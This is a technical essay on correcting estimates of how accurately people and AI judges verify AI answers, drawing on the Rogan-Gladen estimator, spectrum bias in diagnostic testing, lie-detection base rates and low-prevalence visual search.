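In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the correction. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had an estimated sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9%, which gives a corrected figure of 2.4%.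 The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

The denominator, H_c + H_i − 1, is Youden's J. If J is zero, the acceptance rate is the same whatever the share of correct answers. If J is small but not zero, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures. In the example J is 0.45, so an error of one point in q shifts m by 2.2 points. An error of one point in H_c shifts m by almost as much. If the true H_c were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the same acceptance rate would imply that every answer was correct. P would change less than m, falling only from 82.2% to 80%.

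At H_c = 0.78 the formula gives m = 1.05, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below 0 or above 1 means the observed rate could not have arisen from the assumed accuracies at any prevalence. For verification, q has to lie between 1 − H_i and H_c. If it lies outside that range by more than chance would explain, the accuracies from the study do not hold for the people or answers in question. Rounding the result to 100% would be a mistake.

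Such results do occur. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses an AI judge to detect recommended titles that are not in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that looked for defects in the conversations of customer-facing agents and reported none in the main batch. The correction then cannot distinguish a low defect rate from a high one where the judge misses nearly all the defects.

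### Using an AI judge to estimate the share

The acceptance rate can also come from an AI judge, which can accept or reject thousands of answers cheaply. The same formula converts the judge's acceptance rate into m, with the judge's accuracies in place of H_c and H_i. The human accuracies are used only afterwards, in the formula for P. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both correct an AI judge's acceptance rate this way.

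People still have to label some answers to measure the judge's accuracies, but the share of correct answers in this labelled set can differ from the share in the target dataset. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share changes, provided the judge's acceptance rates for correct and for incorrect answers are the same in both sets. A simpler correction, subtracting the judge's average error on the labelled set, does not stay valid, because the average error depends on the share of correct answers.

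This condition often fails when the model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when both models' scores were corrected with one shared set of judge accuracies, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind with one AI judge and 22 points behind with another. The judges were far worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For one judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring the judge's accuracies separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful, with Gemma anywhere from about 60 points behind to 35 or more ahead. Carrying a judge's accuracies over from an old model can therefore be as misleading as carrying over m.

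Even when the correction works, it may not save effort. The human labels used to measure the judge could instead go towards checking a random sample of answers directly. Choi and colleagues compared the two uses in October 2026. Each of eight models judged the other seven models' answers on MMLU-Pro, for a total of 56 pairs. Using the judge took fewer human labels than direct checking for the same precision in only 6 of those pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro.

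A judge can be highly accurate and still not reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with it would take four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 is right on about 80% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would score almost as well. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, which needed about 31% fewer labels than direct checking. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of Llama's answers correctly, and Llama was wrong often enough that accepting every answer would have scored much lower.

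The count of six is also generous because it assumes unlimited free verdicts from the judge and a ready supply of answers already known to be correct or incorrect, which also take human work to find. When Choi and colleagues include the judge's running costs, the six pairs pay off only if a human label costs more than a threshold that ranges from 9 cents to $21.55.

Results vary with the task and the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, and none beat using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels alone on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019) compared several methods in simulations with ordinary classifiers, and this simple correction gave the longest confidence intervals. Some methods that use a classifier's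 graded scores, rather than only its yes-or-no verdicts, did better. More accurate classifiers also gave shorter intervals.

For most verification studies, it is therefore better to estimate m by directly checking a random sample of answers. The acceptance rate is most useful as a cross-check when an organisation already records which answers its staff accept, since it then needs no extra data collection. If the m calculated from it is very different from the m in the direct sample, people's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers probably differs from what the study measured.

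### When the ground-truth labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the labels are right and that m is based on the same definition of "correct" that the participants used. Benchmarks usually score only the final answer, but a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In a test reported in *HoT*, an AI judge found a contradiction or a missing piece of context in 74% of highlighted responses to SpartQA, the benchmark about the positions of objects, although about 65% of the final answers were right. So m is about 65% if "correct" means only that the final answer is right, but at most 26%, by the judge's count, if the reasoning must also be sound.

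Plain labelling mistakes do more harm than their number suggests. Return to the 1,000 answers of which 900 are correct, with H_c = 0.85 and H_i = 0.60. Suppose the labels are wrong for 5% of the answers of each kind, at random:

| | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct (900) | 855 | 45 |
| Really incorrect (100) | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 860 | 140 |

The measured share of correct answers is 86% instead of 90%. Measured accuracy on correct answers hardly changes, at 84.7%, because only 5 of the 860 answers labelled correct are really incorrect. But 45 of the 140 answers labelled incorrect are really correct. People rightly accept most of those 45, but each acceptance counts as a failure to catch an error. Measured accuracy on incorrect answers is (95 × 0.60 + 45 × 0.15) / 140, or 45.5% instead of 60%. The estimate of P falls from 82.5% to 79.3%.

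Showing participants equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers does not help, because the researchers would have to draw the incorrect answers from those 140, and almost a third of the answers they drew would actually be correct.

If the error rates of the labels are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula can be used again to correct m. Choi and colleagues derive this case, treating the human labeller as the imperfect test. In the example, m = (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.90. The measured accuracies of the judge being tested can also be corrected, but only if the labellers' mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the same misleading answers fool both, the study counts their shared mistakes as correct judgements. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports one possible cause of shared mistakes, a labelling form that displayed the AI judge's verdict and so pulled the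 human labels towards it.

Choi and colleagues point out that if the reliability of the labels is unknown, a single label per answer cannot determine m, however many answers there are. Someone has to label answers more than once, or have an expert settle disagreements. When most answers are correct, it is best to start with the small group labelled incorrect. In the example, rechecking just those 140 answers would bring measured H_i back to 60%, m to 90.5% and the estimate of P to 82.4%.

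## Whether the study's answers resemble those in the target dataset

Even with the right value of m, reweighting assumes that people would judge the target dataset's answers as accurately as they judged the study's. Some wrong answers are much easier to catch than others, and some right ones much easier to confirm, so H_c and H_i depend on which answers the researchers chose to show.

### What has to match

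Each answer can be scored by the share of people who would judge it correctly. H_c is the average score of the correct answers, and H_i is the average score of the incorrect ones. H_c carries over to the target dataset only if the study's correct answers have the same average score as the target's correct answers, and H_i carries over only if the same is true of the incorrect answers. H_c and H_i don't have to be equal.

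Statisticians usually state a stronger condition that guarantees this. Under prior probability shift, also called label shift, two datasets differ only in how common each class is. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, defines it for cases with features X and a class Y. If P stands for probabilities in the first dataset and Q for probabilities in the second, then

Q(X in S | Y = y) = P(X in S | Y = y)

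for each class y and every set S of possible features. In a verification study, Y is whether the answer is correct, and X is everything about the question and answer that affects how people judge it. If arithmetic slips make up a third of the incorrect answers in the study, for example, they must also make up a third of the incorrect answers in the target. The averages could match by luck even if this condition failed, but there would be no reason to expect it.

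The condition holds, apart from chance differences, if researchers label a random sample of the target's answers, keep the incorrect ones and discard correct ones at random until the two groups are the same size. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested reweighting in a similar situation. They trained neural networks on 30 medical image classification tasks, measured their performance on balanced test data, and then drew new test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Accuracy on the balanced data differed from accuracy on the new sets by as much as 41 percentage points, while an error measure reweighted to the new proportions remained reliable. But the new sets came from the same collections, so the images within each class were of the same kind throughout.

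Outside such designs, the mix of correct and incorrect answers rarely changes without other things changing too. Tasche notes that prior probability shift is a suitable assumption when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. A flu epidemic makes flu more common without changing its symptoms. An AI answer's correctness does not cause its other features in this way. Question difficulty and model ability affect both whether the answer is right and how hard it is to check, so a dataset with a different m will probably also have a different H_c and H_i.

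Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and people accept 95% of its correct answers to easy questions but only 65% of its correct answers to hard ones. If a study uses 500 questions of each kind, the model gets 450 easy and 250 hard ones right, so m is 70% and H_c is (450 × 0.95 + 250 × 0.65) / 700, or 84%. If the target dataset has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, the model gets 810 easy and 50 hard ones right, so m is 86% and H_c is 93%. Someone who updated m but kept the study's H_c would underestimate P by 7.7 points, even though only the mix of questions had changed.

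### Obvious and subtle errors

A mismatch among the incorrect answers is easier to overlook. Suppose people catch 90% of obvious errors, such as a total that doesn't match the line above it, and 30% of subtle ones, such as a case missing from the reasoning. The study uses equal numbers of each, but 80% of the errors in the target dataset are subtle. As before, m = 0.9 and H_c = 0.85.

| | With the study's errors | With the target's errors |
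|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are subtle | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on incorrect answers (H_i) | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Overall verification accuracy (P) | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 answers | 40 | 58 |

P falls by only 1.8 points even though people miss 45% more errors, because H_i has a weight of 1 − m, or one tenth. An equally large mistake in H_c would shift P by 16.2 points. When m is high, an estimate of P can therefore be nearly right even if the study's errors were nothing like the target's, but the H_i used to calculate it may be far off.

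Answers from a different model could produce an even larger mismatch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the incorrect maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty alone probably don't explain the gap. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

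The AI judges accepted fewer correct solutions to hard problems, partly because they worked out their own answers for comparison and got them wrong. Their accuracy on incorrect solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhu and colleagues also found, using AI raters, that more accurate models' wrong answers were harder to recognise. They compared stages in the training of one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, using wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had misjudged without seeing the reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the raters caught 71.7% of these errors once they saw the reasoning. After further training on preferences between responses, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the preference training made all the model's explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones.

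Neither result measures how much H_i would fall for people. Zhu and colleagues compared their AI raters with 19 students and found moderate agreement, but that comparison did not test whether stronger models' errors are harder for people to catch. They probably are, since people also rely on contradictions and clumsy reasoning as warning signs. If so, raising m for a newer model while keeping an old H_i would overestimate the share of errors that people catch.

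### Questions chosen because people get them wrong

Researchers can also have a good reason to choose questions that create a mismatch with the target dataset. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that participants could not answer from memory, so that participants would pay attention to the AI's response. They wrote 32 two-option questions based on children's books of odd facts, tested them on 50 unaided people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight of these questions with responses from Theta, a fictional AI system that was right half the time.

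When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, participants were right on 67.2% of trials with a correct AI answer and 21.8% of trials with an incorrect one. Each question had only two options, so they agreed with 67.2% of Theta's correct answers and 78.2% of its incorrect ones. Youden's J is −0.11, so they were worse than chance at telling the two apart. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the questions they selected, which made the wrong answers seem more plausible than the right ones, and do not expect it to generalise.

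Selecting questions this way lowers both accuracies, because correct answers sound wrong and incorrect ones sound right. Reweighting the two accuracies doesn't correct for this. At m = 0.9 the formula gives 62.7%, but that estimate is for a dataset in which the AI is usually right and the questions still mislead most people. It would be a poor estimate of how accurately people judge ordinary factual answers.

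The design makes more sense for comparing kinds of help, since every kind was tested on the same questions. For example, adding sources without an explanation raised the two accuracies to 73.4% and 31.8%. These gains might still differ on questions where people's first guess is usually right.

The researchers obtained wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to explain why the incorrect option was correct. Three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right on 30.3% of trials with a self-contradictory explanation and 16.7% of trials with a consistent but wrong one. Kim and colleagues report that the prompted texts resembled ordinary ChatGPT responses. But a model that makes a mistake unprompted may be less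 likely to include figures that refute it.

### Spectrum bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied the same problem since the 1970s under the name spectrum bias. A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the kinds of patients studied, because severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease and some healthy people have conditions that resemble the disease. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) reports a study of a urine dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 adults. Before seeing any test results, doctors estimated each patient's probability of infection. The dipstick's sensitivity was 92% among the 107 patients whose probability they put above 50%, many of whom had typical symptoms, and 56% among the other 259. A clinic that relied on the 92% figure but saw mainly patients with vague symptoms would therefore miss many more infections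 than it expected.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, deliberately produced the effect. They compared four main antibody tests with a slower laboratory reference test on 856 blood samples from a population study in Germany, then repeated the analysis without the 241 samples that were borderline on the reference test. Sensitivity rose for all four tests, by nearly 10 points for one and by 2 points for the best. Specificity hardly changed for the two best tests. The results on clear-cut samples closely resembled the manufacturers' figures. The developers of at least some of the tests had measured accuracy on blood taken before the pandemic and on blood from patients with confirmed infections, which left out many of the difficult cases.

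A study's answers are less likely to resemble those in the target dataset if correct and incorrect answers were selected separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately often include people whose disease status is clearer than in practice. Verification studies usually select correct and incorrect answers separately too, and researchers have a reason to prefer clear-cut answers, because nobody will dispute their ground-truth labels.

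Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical example of adjusting only for prevalence. A test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study comparing hospital patients who have a bacterial infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in a study of the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, combining that prevalence with the first study's figures gives a 78% chance of infection after a positive result, while combining it with the second study's figures gives only 50%.

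Usher-Smith and colleagues also show by simulation that when diagnosis depends on whether some underlying quantity exceeds a threshold, sensitivity tends to rise and specificity to fall as the disease becomes more common. The AI judges followed the same pattern when they assessed stronger models, accepting slightly more of the correct answers and rejecting far fewer of the incorrect ones. In medicine, a review of 23 meta-analyses cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three.

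### From two benchmarks to seventeen

Only three of the 17 benchmarks in the *HoT* estimates, GSM-Symbolic and two subsets of DROP, come from the sources that the study's participants saw. The other 14 are six more arithmetic benchmarks, three question-answering benchmarks and five logic tasks. In its appendix, *HoT* justifies the positive average result by noting that the models were right at least 80% of the time on most of the benchmarks. That is a reason to use a high m, but it does not show that H_c and H_i would stay the same on the other 14 benchmarks.

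The assumption is more plausible for some benchmarks than for others. GSM-Symbolic's problems come from GSM8K, so people probably judge answers to the two about equally well. In one of the logic tasks, however, the reader has to order seven objects from a set of clues, so checking an answer means keeping track of many relations at once. Highlights might help more there than in arithmetic, or they might make a wrong ordering look well supported. In StrategyQA, many of the facts needed to check an answer are not in the question, so highlights cannot link to them. People without outside sources might reject many correct answers because they did not know those facts.

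Even for the benchmarks that participants saw, the estimates use accuracies pooled over arithmetic and reading comprehension. If people were better at catching arithmetic errors than reading errors, the pooled H_i would be too low for GSM-Symbolic and too high for DROP. Calculating the accuracies separately would show how much they vary between just these two kinds of task.

For plain answers, the appendix also assumes that people verify ordinary chain-of-thought answers as accurately as they verified highlighted answers with the tags removed, although the two kinds of answer contain different mistakes. *HoT* reports that highlighting reduced contradictions of the question by 26.7 percentage points on SpartQA and by 10 on StrategyQA. If people notice such contradictions easily, they would catch more than 72% of the errors in ordinary answers, and the estimated advantage of highlights would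 be too large.

At m = 0.9, highlights add 5.1 points to overall accuracy through correct answers and subtract 1.7 through incorrect ones. With the loss unchanged, the overall gain would disappear if highlights raised accuracy on correct answers by only 1.9 points instead of 5.7. With the benefit on correct answers unchanged, highlights would have to lower accuracy on incorrect answers by about 51 points instead of 17 to cancel the gain. The estimate for the logic tasks therefore depends mostly on whether highlights help people recognise correct logical reasoning, which the experiment did not test.

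Including a logic benchmark in the 120 answers would have given some evidence about five of the 17 estimates. The study didn't include one, so the 3.33-point average gain is best read as the gain if people judged answers from all 17 benchmarks as they judged those from the two in the study.

### Making the study's answers more representative

The best remedy is to label a random sample of the target dataset's answers as correct or incorrect, then randomly draw as many as the study needs from each group. If incorrect answers are scarce, researchers can use every one in the sample. They should not replace an answer because it is dull, long or hard to explain. If some answers are too long for participants to read in the time available, researchers can exclude them, but should then also exclude such answers from the target dataset and from m.

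Einhauser and colleagues used a similar design because their reference test was slow. Of 4,185 people, they gave it to nearly everyone who had been positive on at least one of three antibody tests, plus a random sample of about the same size from everyone else. They then weighted each person by the inverse of their chance of being selected. This restored the proportions of the full population without leaving out the borderline cases.

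When the study's answers already exist, researchers can divide them into finer groups and weight each group by its share of the target dataset. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, this replaces equal weights with 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42. Grouping by benchmark, type of error or question difficulty might be useful. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured difficulty by how often a range of models solved each problem, which requires no human judgments.

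This weighting works only if the answers within each group are about equally hard to judge in the study and in the target. We also have to estimate how common each group is in the target, for instance by sorting a random sample of its errors into obvious and subtle ones. Weighting cannot help with a group that the study left out, such as the logic tasks in *HoT*. If the shares in the target are unknown, a study should still report accuracy for each group, as Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend for medical tests, so that readers can apply their own shares.

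Finally, researchers can have a few people judge some of the target's answers. Godau and colleagues call such validation on data from the new setting indispensable, even though their reweighting method can produce an estimate without it. The check needs enough incorrect answers to be informative. Among 100 answers drawn in the target's natural mix, only about ten would be wrong. People would catch about six of them if H_i were 0.60 and about four if it were 0.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With one judgment on each of 50 incorrect answers from the target, the expected numbers are 30 and 21. A similar check on correct answers matters more for P, because at m = 0.9 an error in H_c has nine times the weight of an equal error in H_i.

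## Whether people judge the same way when errors are rare

People may judge answers differently in a study than in the target setting, even if the answers are very similar. A typical study shows equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while someone checking a good model's work may see one wrong answer in ten or in a hundred. Reweighting uses the study's H_c and H_i unchanged, so it assumes that neither accuracy depends on m or on what people believe m to be.

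People may judge differently when errors are rare, because someone who can't tell whether an answer is right has to guess, and the sensible guess depends on how often the model is right. People can learn how often the model is right from instructions, feedback on earlier judgments or the model's reputation. Long runs of correct answers may also make them tired or careless.

### How a shift would change the estimate

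In the earlier example, the target dataset has m = 0.9, and a balanced study measured H_c = 0.85 and H_i = 0.60. Suppose the same people accept answers more readily when nearly every answer they see is right, so that H_c rises to 0.92 and H_i falls to 0.40.

| Per 1,000 answers | With the study's accuracies | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 900) | 765 | 828 |
| Incorrect answers rejected (of 100) | 60 | 40 |
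| Incorrect answers accepted | 40 | 60 |
| Overall verification accuracy (P) | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The reweighted estimate of overall accuracy (P) is 4.3 points too low, even though people accept 50% more incorrect answers than it implies. By the break-even formula, a 7-point gain in accuracy on correct answers and a 20-point loss on incorrect ones raise P whenever the share of AI answers that are correct (m) is above 20/27, or 74%.

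Such a shift could happen in two ways. In signal detection theory, the standard model of yes-or-no judgments, each answer gives the person some amount of evidence that it is right. The evidence follows one bell curve for correct answers and another for incorrect answers. Correct answers give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap, and the person accepts an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The distance between the curves is the person's sensitivity, d′ = z(H_c) + z(H_i), where z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. When H_c is 0.85 and H_i is 0.60, d′ is 1.29. If d′ stays the same and the threshold moves so that H_i falls to 0.40, H_c rises to 0.94 and P rises to 88.5%.

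People might instead accept a third of the answers unread and check the rest as carefully as before. H_i is then two thirds of 0.60, or 0.40, and H_c is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.85, or 0.90. P is 85%, still above the original 82.5%, so at this mix of correct and incorrect answers, people can raise their overall accuracy by leaving a third of the answers unchecked.

### The same formula in lie detection

Lie-detection researchers have used this formula for over two decades. In a typical experiment, people watch or read statements and judge each one honest or deceptive. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published a probability model of the accuracy of these judgments in 2001. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine gives essentially the formula for P, with truths in place of correct answers and lies in place of incorrect ones.

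Levine explains why the two accuracies differ. People judge more than half of all messages honest, a tendency called truth bias, so they are right more often about truths than about lies.

Truth bias also fixes the slope of the line. Write t for the share of messages that people judge honest when half of them are. Since t = (H_c + 1 − H_i) / 2, it follows that

H_c − H_i = 2t − 1

In the running example, t is 0.625 and the slope is 0.25. Two groups with the same truth bias have the same slope, even if one is much better at telling truths from lies.

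If H_c and H_i stay fixed, accuracy should rise in a straight line as the share of honest messages grows. Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes (2006) varied that share and found that accuracy was, in the words of their title, "a predictable linear function" of it. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with live interaction in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. In three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, they found a linear effect whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it. The average correlation was 0.61, so the share of honest messages accounted for roughly 37% of the variation in accuracy.

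This is good evidence that the mix matters, but weaker evidence that the two accuracies stay fixed. Suppose that H_c gains 1.75 points and H_i loses 5 points for every ten-point rise in m, which reproduces the shift in the example above:

| Share of correct answers (m) | P if both accuracies stay fixed | P if they shift with m |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.5% | 79.8% |
| 30% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
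| 70% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

As the share of truths grows, overall accuracy follows a straight line if accuracy on truths and on lies is fixed, and a U-shaped curve if they shift. The steady rise that Levine and colleagues found is evidence against a shift this large across the whole range, since accuracy should then have risen again when most messages were lies. But from 50% truths upwards, the range that matters for a good model, both columns rise, and at 70% they differ by only half a point. Comparing accuracy on truths alone, and on lies alone, at each mix would show a shift much more clearly than overall accuracy does.

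Researchers also disagree about how well people can sense deception. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to a 2015 critique by Burgoon, defends the view that truth bias makes people insensitive to lies, so the proportion of honest messages affects accuracy whether or not the judge interacts with the speaker. According to the rival account, Interpersonal Deception Theory, people do respond to whether a speaker is honest. A linear effect of the proportion on accuracy cannot settle the dispute, because its slope depends only on truth bias.

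We would also expect a straight line if the judges never learned the mix. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, told people about it directly. Their 80 participants judged whether fictitious players of a trivia game, all of whom denied cheating, were telling the truth. In training, participants learned how often each of four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice, went with honesty. The rates ranged from 20% to 80%. The researchers then told one group that the game was easy, so most denials were honest, and the other that it was hard, so most were lies. Participants got no feedback on the 80 judgments that followed.

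The group expecting honesty judged 57% of the denials truthful, compared with 41% in the group expecting lies. When the cue was useless because it accompanied honesty exactly half the time, the figures were 67% and 41%. The gap narrowed as the cues became more informative, and with the most informative cues, whether people expected honesty or lies made little or no difference.

If the same holds for AI answers, the fixed-accuracy assumption is safest where people can check an answer conclusively. Someone who multiplies 17 by 241 gets 4,097 whatever they expected of the model, but someone judging a legal argument outside their field has much less evidence to use and will probably rely more on the model's record.

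### Rare targets in visual search

The strongest evidence against fixed accuracies comes from studies of people searching images for rare targets. Psychologists usually put a target in half the images, whereas breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran a simulated baggage search. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments gave similar results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some studies where at most a tenth of the images contained one.

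Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among specialists. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workflow of a hospital screening service. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing that a case did not belong. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers.

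The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though that difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

These figures allow a rough test of reweighting. If a cancer counts as an incorrect answer and calling a patient back counts as a rejection, the laboratory session gives H_c = 73% and H_i = 88%, and the clinic gives H_c = 80% and H_i = 70%. Reweighting the laboratory figures to 1% cancers predicts an overall accuracy of 73.2%, but the clinic's figures give 79.9%. The prediction is therefore nearly seven points too low, and it implies 12 misses per 100 cancers instead of 30.

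The two settings differed in more than the proportion of cases with cancer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that proportion. In the laboratory, a false alarm had no consequences for anyone, which alone could have made the radiologists more willing to call something abnormal. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the difference in setting but argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They could not have run the 50% condition there, since radiologists would have noticed at once that half their patients had cancer. Looking for a tumour is also a different task from following an argument, although it is somewhat like searching a page of working for one bad step.

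### Feedback, experience and attention

Rare targets do not always have this effect. It appears to be driven by feedback, according to a review by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Most of the change is in people's threshold rather than their sensitivity, as an earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz confirmed. When people looked for road hazards or matched unfamiliar faces, rare targets led to more misses only if people learned after each judgment whether they had been right. When novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells, feedback made both groups more reluctant to report the rare kind, but their thresholds did not reliably change without it.

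The shift may not always be towards accepting answers. In some classification tasks without feedback, people began to count borderline cases as belonging to a category as it became rarer. Someone checking AI answers might likewise start to treat clumsy but correct answers as wrong when real errors become rare. H_i would then rise and H_c would fall, and at m = 0.9 overall accuracy would probably drop.

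Everyday verification falls between these conditions. People who reject a right answer and redo the work usually find out that it was right, but they may never find out about a wrong answer they accepted. This feedback should make them more accepting over time, but a ten-question study is too short for that to happen. Telling participants what share of the answers are wrong may not fully substitute for experience, since *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect a search differently when people form them from experience than when they come from instructions.

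Attention matters as well as expectation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often the attention of 60 people drifted while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays. Their title states their conclusion: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence people need to call something a target and one for how long they search before giving up. In verification, giving up early would mean accepting an answer after a glance, like the third of answers accepted unread in the example above.

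A short study will tend to miss such lapses, and its data cleaning may remove those it does record. *HoT*, for example, excluded judgments made in under five seconds, which could have removed some. But when a worker accepts an answer in three seconds during a long day with few errors, the employer may need to know about it.

Practice rounds can also affect later judgments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only one raised detection. It placed short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback between longer blocks with rare targets and no feedback. It also produced more false alarms. The bursts seem to have worked by leading people to expect more targets than there were. A balanced practice round with feedback could likewise make participants in a verification study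 more suspicious than the people whose accuracy the study is meant to estimate.

### Running the study at a realistic mix

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving participants the mix of correct and incorrect answers they would meet in practice. Recchia and colleagues did so in both of their experiments on oversight. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was correct most but not all of the time. Every question had two options. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, a constructed language, so few participants could answer from their own knowledge.

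In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answers, recorded beforehand, were right on exactly three of the four. Participants were 55% accurate before the chat and 71% accurate after it, significantly below the 75% that the model scored alone. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, and the others reached 69%.

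Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly, so H_i was 37.5%. An overall accuracy of 71% then implies an H_c of about 82%. The 37.5% figure overstates how often people rejected a wrong answer, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the chat.

People had far more time in Study 2. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. Ten other people who did the research without an AI answer scored 73%.

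Average scores were similar, but individual scores varied more in the group without AI. Their standard deviation was 12 points, and two people scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Among people who saw only GPT-4's answer, the standard deviation was 4 points. We would expect such a small spread if most of them usually followed the AI, because anyone who always followed it would score exactly 75%.

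When GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants even became more confident in it after researching it. This was also true in the second wave of recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues quote one participant who could not resolve a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a sensible guess when checking fails, but people would have less reason to make it in a balanced study where nobody knows the model's record.

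Measuring at a realistic mix gives an estimate for that mix without assuming that people behave the same way at other mixes, but it does not show whether they do. In these experiments, every participant saw a 75% share of correct answers and knew that the AI was usually right. The low H_i in Study 1 could be due to the mix, to what the researchers told people, or to hard questions. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions on COVID-19 claims, where the AI was right about half the time, H_c was 84% and H_i was 37%, almost the same as in Study 1. This might suggest that the mix makes little difference, but the questions, people and models also differed.

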